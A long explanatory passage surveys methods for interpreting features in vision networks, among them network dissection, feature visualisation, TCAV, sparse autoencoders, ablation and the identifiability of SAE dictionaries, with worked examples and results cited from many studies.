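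No one could have predicted this from a saliency map of an ordinary basketball photograph, because the new image has different pixels in different places and shares only features with the photograph. The result is weaker than it seems, though, because the last convolutional layer is so close to the class scores that pieces chosen to match its activations should favour the class. The procedure worked for only 30% of the classes when it used directions from an earlier layer.

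*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions at once by joining saliency maps to named concepts such as "yellow beak". A language model generates concepts for each class, and a segmentation program finds them in the photographs. The direction for each concept is the network's average activations on regions that show it minus the average on regions that show other concepts. In a new image, the method marks the places where the activations match this direction and where an attribution method also finds a contribution to the class score.

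Each concept's weight is the relative drop in the probability of the class when the concept's region is covered up. If covering the beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the beak's weight is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75.

Elisha and colleagues tested the maps by revealing the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how quickly the class probability rose. On ImageNet, the maps scored 59.1 for ResNet50, compared with 58.0 for the best of eight pixel-based methods. The benefit was larger in a study of 58 people, who saw a highlighted region and chose the matching concept from five. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept methods and 20% for guessing.

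The names are less certain than the locations. Covering a yellow beak removes its colour, shape and everything else in the region, so the drop in probability can't show that the colour mattered. The list of concepts comes from a language model, so it can include only patterns that have a name. The method doesn't yet produce such maps for vision transformers, because positions in their layers don't correspond as closely to positions in the image.

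### One feature, many pixel patterns

The contrast detector outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). "The left pixel is white and the right one is black" describes only one of these images, while "the pixels differ" describes both and lets us predict what happens if we flip them. The second description is still about pixels, but it states the relation between them, which is the feature. A list of separate values or scores leaves out that relation.

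The number of pixel patterns that can produce the same response grows quickly with the size of the image. Of the 512 possible black-and-white patches of nine pixels, 48 give a sum of exactly 2 in the 3 × 3 edge filter. Later layers increase the number further by merging cases. For example, a unit in InceptionV1 responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. In principle, we could list every image that activates this unit, but the list would be extremely long, and we would have to run the network to find out which images belong on it.

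Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, give a causal argument for explaining classifiers with units larger than pixels. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, for whom *X* helps to explain *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Changing a single background pixel usually has no effect on a classifier's output, but changing the whole background or the lighting can have a large effect. The background is therefore a better candidate for an explanation than any of its pixels. Such macro-level variables are also closer to what people can act on, as when a photographer chooses another background but wouldn't adjust one pixel.

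This supports the claim about explanation and, less directly, the claim about sums. If single pixels have no effect but all of them together do, their effects don't just add up. But if each pixel has a tiny effect, those effects could add up to a large one, so the background example alone can't establish an interaction. Sani and colleagues accept that features are computed from pixels. In their diagram, the true label affects the macro-level variables, these affect the pixels, and only the pixels feed into the classifier's output.

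A classifier's input pixels are all known, but a researcher who chooses macro-level variables may leave out an important one. Suppose a disease causes two signs on an X-ray and the classifier uses only one. The other sign will still be correlated with the classifier's answer, because both come from the same disease. A researcher who left out the sign the classifier uses might conclude that it uses the other. Sani and colleagues also construct an example in which omitting one feature makes another's Shapley value zero, although its correct value is not zero. To address this, they use a statistical method to look for causes while allowing for unmeasured common causes.

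An account that includes only visible features can't explain adversarial examples, in which an invisible alteration to the image changes the classifier's answer. If the alteration changes a non-robust feature, adding that feature to the account would help. If it exploits a fault in one particular network, there may be no better explanation than the changed pixels and the network's weights.

### Whether the features are emergent

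Philosophers have asked whether learned features are emergent in a stronger sense than being produced by training. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, Paul Humphreys discusses CNNs in terms of conceptual emergence, which occurs when we have to introduce a new way of representing something in order to understand it. CNNs seem to fit because their layers resemble levels, each with new representations that nobody could interpret at first.

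Humphreys compares a CNN layer's activations to a sinogram, the raw record of a CT scan. Most people can't interpret a sinogram until a mathematical transformation turns it into a picture of the body. Similarly, techniques that map a layer's activations back to pixels produce pictures showing that the first layer represents edges and the next represents combinations of edges. Humphreys thinks this counts against calling the process emergent, because the impression of emergence weakens once we can follow how each layer builds its representations from those of the layer before. He leaves open whether the pictures might be partly a product of the transformation used to make them.

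Compositionality supports the claim that features are computed from pixels, and it also means that people can follow the computation step by step. It doesn't count against the other two claims. The contrast detector is fully compositional, since it adds two units that are easy to understand, but it isn't a sum of pixel contributions. The same is true of the dog-head circuit, where a snout raises the activation only if there is a neck on the other side. Following the steps also requires features, because we understand a head in terms of snouts and necks, and a curve in terms of edges. Without these intermediate descriptions, we would have a very long formula in the pixels and no composition to follow.

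In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio argues for the opposite conclusion, using a different definition of emergence as complex behaviour that comes from the interaction of simple parts. The main evidence is that networks trained only to name scenes, such as conference rooms or cemeteries, develop units that respond to beds, cars or trees, even though nobody supplied labels for these objects. The units of different layers also have the same structure, so nothing in a single unit determines that it will respond to trees. López-Rubio adds that the result is structurally unpredictable, because neither the training goal nor the learning algorithm refers to any object within the scene.

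This is a good argument that the categories come from training and from regularities in the photographs. It supports the claim about sums less well than the word "interaction" suggests, because the units of a network without any nonlinear step also interact, yet the network's outputs are weighted sums of the pixels. The definition of a category gives more support to the claim about explanation. López-Rubio defines a unit's category as the set of all images that activate the unit above some threshold, so one category covers many pixel patterns. People then decide whether that set matches a concept they have.

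The philosophers Humphreys and López-Rubio both accept that each layer computes its features from the layer before, so they disagree less about the networks than about what the word means. Humphreys asks whether we can understand the steps afterwards, while López-Rubio asks whether we could have predicted the result.

The answer to the second question also changes as theory improves. Researchers can now partly explain why first-layer filters become localised, but no theory yet predicts that a network trained to name scenes will contain a unit for beds.

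## How features are found and tested in a trained model

Before researchers can say that a scene classifier contains a unit for beds, they need a way to match the unit's activity to something in the image. They mainly use four methods, which start from different material:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Images with outlined and named objects, parts and materials | A name for each unit, with a score |
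| Feature visualisation | One unit | A synthetic image that excites it |
| Concept activation vectors | Examples of one concept, plus random images | A direction for the concept, and its effect on a class score |
| Sparse autoencoders | A layer's activations on many images | A dictionary of directions without names |

Each method yields a hypothesis about which feature some part of the network responds to. Researchers usually test separately whether the network uses that feature, by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output.

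### Network dissection

Network dissection treats each unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing in photographs, and scores how well it does. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several datasets in which objects, parts, materials and textures had names, most of them with exact outlines. They enlarged each unit's map of activations to the size of the image and marked the positions where the activation was among the unit's highest 0.5% across the dataset. They then compared the marked region with the outline of every concept, using the intersection over union (IoU):

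```
IoU = (area in both the marked region and the concept) / (area in either)
```

Suppose a unit marks 100 positions, lamps cover 150, and 50 positions are in both groups. The score is 50 / (100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25. Each unit is named after its best-matching concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. Other cut-offs changed the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks.

Human raters then judged whether the names fitted the marked regions. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the names and 82% of the descriptions. The names did worse there because the dataset had few words for simple patterns. These percentages cover only units that people could describe consistently.

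In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to VGG-16, a CNN trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. This time a segmentation program drew the outlines, and the marked region was where a unit's activations were in their top 1%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer included detectors for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched "airplane". The feature is emergent, because the training labels include "airfield" and "hangar" but none for airplanes.

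Unit 150 had an IoU of only 0.09, but the highest possible score is often low. The marked region always covers 1% of the total area, so a concept that covers either 10% or 0.1% can't score above 0.1.

Bau and colleagues tested unit 150 as an airplane detector by running the network on new photographs from ImageNet. They counted an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%, against 50% for guessing. Even so, most images above the threshold don't show an airplane, because only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the error rate is the same for airplanes and for other images, about 14%, only one in 85 of the images above the threshold shows an airplane.

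Names for single units would mean little if random directions in a layer matched concepts just as well. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that units seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. The 2017 study tested this by randomly rotating the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the drop wasn't caused by lost information. The original units must therefore be special in some way.

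Network dissection typically fails when a unit tracks something outside the method's list of concepts. The unit then gets a low score or a misleading name. For example, the method named one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". It would probably not give InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors a useful name.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation needs no list of concepts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that raises a unit's activation. This is gradient ascent on the image, with the network's weights fixed. The objective has the form

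```
x* = the image x that maximises  a(x) − λ R(x)
```

where *a* is the unit's activation, *R* is a regulariser that penalises unwanted images, and λ sets its strength. Without regularisation, the result tends to look like noise, much like the alterations in adversarial examples. *R* can penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, for example. Many programs also shift and rotate the image slightly during the optimisation, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

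Regularisation makes the picture readable, but it also determines part of what the picture shows. For example, the 3 × 3 edge filter from the worked example has weights of −1, 0 and 1 in its three columns, so its activation is highest when the left column is black and the right column is white. A mild penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would make the middle column grey. The picture would then show a smooth gradient, even though the middle column has no effect on the activation.

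### How much the pictures help people

A visualisation that explains a unit should help people predict what the unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, then two new photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly. People who saw synthetic visualisations picked the strongly activating photograph 82% of the time, and people with no reference images did little better than chance. People who saw ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Experts did no better than lay people.

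People can do this task without knowing exactly what in the image matters. Someone who thinks a unit responds to whole dogs will usually pick the right photograph even if the unit actually responds to dogs' eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore used two copies of the same photograph, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a different place. Participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, 68% with synthetic visualisations, and 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference images, including photographs. The synthetic visualisations had no clear advantage, even though they might isolate the eyes, which a photograph of a dog always shows together with the face.

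Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the easier task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, testing 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and datasets didn't improve their accuracy, and they did slightly worse on the ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than on InceptionV1.

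In the easy version, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs near the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic visualisations it fell almost to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. People therefore learn surprisingly little from the pictures at the very top of the range about the activations just below it.

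Such studies are also expensive. Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead proposes automatic measures, such as how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and compares them with human judgements.

### Visualisations that mislead

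Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation, and then built a new unit A:

```
B = max(0, D − k·E)
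C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C
```

Here *k* is a large constant, such as 1,000. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A matches the feather unit's activation. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A matches the donut unit's activation. Visualising A therefore produces a donut, even though A responds to feathers in photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the visualisations in InceptionV1's last layer this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, they replaced the donut unit with a hard-coded picture of the Mona Lisa.

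An ordinary network has no such circuit, but it might still process visualisations and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified InceptionV1 by making visualisations for the class units in the last layer and comparing their activations with those of real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a photograph's activations were about as similar to those of its own class's visualisation as to those of photographs from a different class, and the similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore excite a "cat" unit even though most of the network processes it differently from photographs of cats. The test covered only class units, so it doesn't show how well visualisations work for a curve detector, which has only a few layers before it.

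Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function generally don't determine the rest of it. For example, *x* and *x*¹⁰ both rise from 0 to 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but at *x* = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. Likewise, two units can have the same most and least activating images, with the same activations on them, yet respond in opposite ways to another image. This is a worst-case result, and people in the experiments did beat chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always viewing them alongside examples from the dataset.

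### Concept activation vectors

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can define it with examples and look for it in a whole layer instead of a single unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find a direction for "striped", the researcher runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network up to a chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

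The next step measures how a class score changes when the activations move slightly in this direction:

```
S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v
```

Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for the image *x*, and let *h* compute a class score, such as the score for "zebra", from those activations. Suppose the layer has two units, the direction *v* for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of *h* for one zebra photograph is (2, −1). The sensitivity *S* is the dot product of the gradient and *v*, which is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because *S* is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

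Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebras. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies how much the vectors vary with the choice of random images.

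In two Inception networks, the method showed that "red" mattered for classifying fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Thirty photographs per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered for dumbbells. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, signs of moderate disease had high scores for the "mild" grade, which fits the network's tendency to grade mild cases as more severe than they are.

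A controlled experiment gives better evidence that TCAV scores are right. Kim and colleagues wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the image. To find out what each network had learned to use, they tested it on photographs without captions. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the image. For cucumbers, some relied on the image and others on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps for the same networks identified the more important of the two cues only 52% of the time.

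TCAV typically fails when concepts are correlated. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained a network to detect striped triangles in artificial images where triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" got a high TCAV score, although colour was irrelevant to the label and the network recognised every striped triangle in the test set, red or not. The vector for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle". Because the TCAV score counts only the sign of *S*, a small overlap can be enough to produce a high score. If the class score depends only on a triangle direction, (0, 1), and the vector for "red" is (0.96, 0.28), then *S* is 0.28 for every image and "red" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

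The result can also depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, though the vectors recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the majority for 14% of combinations of concept and class. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts. They also found that a vector can represent a concept at only one position, such as stripes on the left. This can mislead researchers, but they can also use it to test whether position affects the network's output.

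### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to unrelated features, so no single name is correct for them. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, this unit appears to respond to two unrelated features rather than to something that cats and cars share.

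Superposition is the leading explanation. Suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates two of them. There are six possible pairs, so four units can store six features. A cat face might activate units 1 and 2, and a car front units 2 and 3. Unit 2 is then polysemantic, but a later unit can still detect cat faces by computing

```
max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1)
```

The cat-face detector gives 1 for a cat face and 0 for each of the other five features. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If a cat face appears along with the feature that uses units 3 and 4, all four units are active, and the detectors for all six features give 1. Cat faces and car fronts rarely appear in the same place in a photograph, so sharing a unit between them rarely causes errors.

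A polysemantic unit doesn't prove that there is superposition. When Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's axes, each new unit mixed several old ones, but the layer stored no more features than before.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that overlap in the units, researchers can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few directions *d*ᵢ from a large dictionary:

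```
f = max(0, W x + c)
x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖
```

The first line computes how active each dictionary feature is, and the second rebuilds the layer's activations from these values. Training adjusts *W*, *c*, *b* and the directions to minimise the loss. As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, one term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors and the other penalises feature activity. In the four-unit example, an image of a cat face gives *x* = (1, 1, 0, 0). The SAE can rebuild this from two single-unit directions, with a penalty of 2λ, or from a single "cat face" direction, (1, 1, 0, 0), with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so the penalty favours the single direction.

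People have to name the features after finding them, usually from the images that activate them, because there is no list of concepts to start from. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) shows that earlier methods for extracting concepts from vision models can also be seen as dictionary learning.

Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. The training data for each SAE was 5 billion sets of activations, taken from ten positions per ImageNet photograph. Gorton tested the features in layer 3b with drawn curves, as in the earlier work on curve detectors. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations between them that no single unit responds to.

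The SAE also split a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The unit's main components were a feature for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised λ, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger, which suggests that the double feature was a failure of the SAE. The change also shows that the features depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic survey, so they don't show what share of InceptionV1's polysemantic units an SAE can separate.

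Many features in a large dictionary may never become active. One way to reduce this problem is a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest values:

```
z = TopK( W (x − b) + c )
x̂ = D z + b
```

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied this version, with *k* = 32, to five later layers of the network. One layer contained features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both fed into a feature for animal faces in the next layer, which fed into features for white fur and dogs' legs. This resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced by hand, but the evidence is again selected examples.

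Researchers also use SAEs to compare networks, as in *SPARC* and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. As an alternative to SAEs, *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) separates the features of a polysemantic unit by the circuits that feed into it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well and still describe the network poorly. Its training loss contains no term for the classifier's output, so a direction can help reconstruct the activations without affecting any class score. Repeated training runs can also produce different dictionaries of features.

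### From correlation to use

Unit 150 is active when the image contains an airplane, but the later layers may not use it. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers use ablation. They set the unit's activation to zero, leave everything else as it was and measure the change in the output. They can also ablate a direction, as Sanghavi did with the one that the depth probe reads.

Ablating a single unit usually has little effect on a network's overall accuracy, because most classes don't depend on that unit. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that it can seriously reduce accuracy on some classes.

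Bau and colleagues measured the effect class by class in VGG-16. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed larger groups from the last convolutional layer without retraining the network:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
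| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. Twenty units are therefore nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, and the network can hardly do so without them. Results for the other classes were similar. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

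Bau and colleagues chose the units whose removal did the most damage, so some damage was expected, although they reduced this problem by ranking the units on training images and measuring accuracy on others. The more informative result is that the damage was so specific to ski resorts. Still, the 20 units also help the model recognize other classes, since overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and losing one class out of 365 completely would lower it by at most 0.27 points.

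The units were named by a separate procedure, so the match between the four most important ones and things found at ski resorts is good evidence for the names. But removing the "snow" unit shows that the unit matters, not that it tracks snow. When Bau and colleagues made adversarial versions of photographs, such as a ski resort that the network classified as a bedroom, the "snow" and "mountain" units became less active and the "bed" and "sofa" units more active, even though the photograph still showed snow and no bed. Ablation can't reveal this kind of mismatch between a unit's name and what activates it.

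Researchers can also switch units on. The clearest example uses an image generator rather than a classifier. Bau and colleagues forced 20 "door" units to be active at one place in a generated picture of a church, and a door appeared there in a size and style that suited the building. The same change had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree. Removing 20 "tree" units reduced the area of trees by 53%, so other units must also contribute to them. TCAV's sensitivity is a small-scale version of such a test, since it measures the effect of a very small change along a direction.

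A unit can contribute to a class score even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose the score depends on max(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are the activations of two units and both equal 1. Setting either activation to 0 leaves the maximum at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. However, ablating many units at once can produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage.

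### What the tests can establish

If a linear classifier can separate striped images from others using a layer's activations, that layer contains information about stripes. Similarly, if a unit's active region matches a concept far better than chance, the unit carries information about that concept. Neither result shows that the network uses the information. In Nicolson and colleagues' artificial images, for example, colour could have a clear direction in the network's activations even when it was irrelevant to the label.

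Ablating or activating a component can show that it affects an output, at least for the images tested. This holds even if the component's name is wrong, for example if a unit named "snow" responds to any bright, smooth surface.

To test the name itself, a researcher has to use it to predict what happens on new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the utility of an explanation as the improvement it brings to people's predictions:

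```
utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)
```

An explanation can be good enough for one kind of prediction but nearly useless for another. With synthetic visualisations, the utility was about 0.3 when people chose between two very different photographs, but only 0.08 when they judged which part of a photograph mattered.

Researchers would have to combine these tests to show that a network recognises ski resorts by their snow. They could predict how changing only the snow in new photographs will affect the unit's activation and the class score before making the change. They could then repeat the change with the unit's activation held fixed and check whether the score changes less.

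## What a feature-level explanation leaves undetermined

Suppose a researcher ran this whole test on snow and ski resorts, and every prediction came true. The explanation would achieve more than a list of pixel scores, which may predict how the output responds to a change no better than guessing. But a colleague who analysed the same network might have found different features, traced a different circuit or given the unit a different name, and still passed the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and the criteria in use, apart from trivial relabelling such as renumbering the features. Feature-level explanations often aren't identifiable. They can leave open which features a layer contains, how the network computes with them, what they mean and whether the output depends on them.

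### Two runs, two dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so researchers can train it twice on the same activations and compare the two dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, did this for several vision models. They paired each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other, chose the pairing with the best overall match, and averaged the cosines:

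```
stability = max over pairings of  (1/k) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)
```

Here *k* is the number of directions, and *d*′ᵢ is the partner of *d*ᵢ. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

A TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, had a stability of 0.54. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between matched features from different training runs. Fel and colleagues interpret the score, as a first approximation, as half the features surviving and the other half being new. But the average would be the same if every feature's direction had turned by about 57 degrees. In one of their examples, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its match in another run, so an explanation of why the model recognises rabbits would change with the random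 seed.

| Method, on DINOv2 | Variation explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparseness penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Convex NMF, an older method | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The last row is their remedy. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including where the network never produces activations. In an archetypal SAE, each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If the data consisted of (4, 0) and (0, 2), for example, (2, 1) would be allowed but (−1, 3) would not. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first summarise the data as 32,000 cluster centres *C*:

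```
D = W C + Λ
```

The SAE learns the weights *W* and a small correction Λ, which lets the directions differ slightly from the averages. This version explains almost as much of the variation as a TopK SAE and is far more stable. It also did better on a test of whether each object in a four-object collage has a single feature that signals it. On DINOv2, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 81% for TopK.

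Some of the stability may come from the set-up rather than the data. In Fel and colleagues' published code, *W* starts at the same values every time, so runs that share their cluster centres also start with the same dictionary. Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialisation and to the metric used to measure stability. If all runs start with the same dictionary, their agreement is weaker evidence that the activations determine the directions.

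### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can have the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore compared what happens when a researcher removes them. For each feature, Li subtracted its contribution from one layer and recorded the change δ in the model's output, then did the same with the feature's match from another run to get δ′. The error is

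```
error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²
```

where the sums run over images. Li counted a match as successful if the error was at most 0.25. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the size just passes.

The experiment used DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so the successes aren't due to chance. But in the worst setting, the effect of removing a feature depended on the random seed for 88% of pairs.

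Li also derived the error at the layer itself, before the later layers process the change:

```
error at the layer = 1 + r² − 2 r c ρ
```

Here *c* is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree across image patches, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical (*c* = *r* = 1) but ρ is only 0.5, the error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, as large as if the researcher had removed nothing in the second case. Stability scores based on directions alone can therefore overstate how similar two dictionaries are in use.

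### One dictionary, several codes

Suppose every run did find the same dictionary. Each image would still need a code, which lists the active features and their strengths, and the dictionary may not determine it. Take the layer with four units that stores six features, one for each pair of units. If all four units are active, there are three equally good codes:

```
(1, 1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1)
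             = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1)
             = (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0)
```

Each code uses two features and reconstructs the activations perfectly. If the first pair in the top row stands for a cat face, only one of the three explanations mentions a cat.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that there is an SAE dictionary that doesn't determine which features an input activates. For any continuous encoder that produces sparse codes with this dictionary, another continuous encoder reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different features for some inputs. A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable feature activations, though the theorem doesn't show that every dictionary has this problem.

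Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with a small error.
- Features that appear in the codes of any two inputs are nearly independent of one another.
- The features occur in enough different combinations, so that, for example, no two of them always occur together.
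- Within each combination, the strengths of the features vary enough.

The second condition has a precise form, called the approximate restricted isometry property. Take any two codes that occur in the data, and let *z* be any set of strengths, positive or negative, for the features in them. Then

```
(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖D z‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²
```

for some small δ. In words, adding up the features must roughly preserve the length of the code. The four-unit layer fails this condition if the first two of its codes both occur. Giving the features in the first code a strength of 1 and those in the second a strength of −1 makes ‖*z*‖² equal to 4, but the features cancel and *D z* is zero.

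The theorem's bound on the difference between the two SAEs approaches zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues made three changes to bring real SAEs closer to the theorem's conditions: they allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for violating the isometry property, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. On synthetic data with randomly chosen directions, these changes raised the overlap between the features active in two runs from 11% to 99.7%.

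The gains were much smaller on DINOv2. The first two changes raised the overlap from 52% to 59%, but the refined encoder then lowered it to 36%, despite having the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficult optimisation. Their ordinary TopK SAE for DINOv2 had a dictionary similarity of 0.84, far above the 0.54 that Fel and colleagues measured. The two groups used different dictionary sizes and training recipes, and slightly different formulas, so neither number is a fixed property of SAEs or of DINOv2.

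### Searching for a code instead of guessing it

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, compared several kinds of SAE under the same conditions. They built synthetic activations of 768 numbers from a known dictionary, with about 60 features active at a time, and measured how well a TopK SAE recovered the truth as the dictionary grew:

| Features in the true dictionary | Recovery of directions | Recovery of strengths | Variation explained |
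|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 81% |
| 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 65% |
| 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 40% |
| 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 40% |

The first score is the average cosine between true and learned directions after matching. Random directions would score roughly 0.14 because there are so many to match. The sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features therefore explained 40% of the variation with directions that were almost unrelated to the true ones.

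Choi and colleagues suspected the encoder, which estimates each code in a single step. Their alternative, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For every input, it searches for the best sparse code under the current dictionary, then corrects the strengths, which the sparseness penalty makes too small. It updates the dictionary only after this correction. A second penalty makes similar directions less likely to be active together. ConSDL recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those where some features were much rarer than others.

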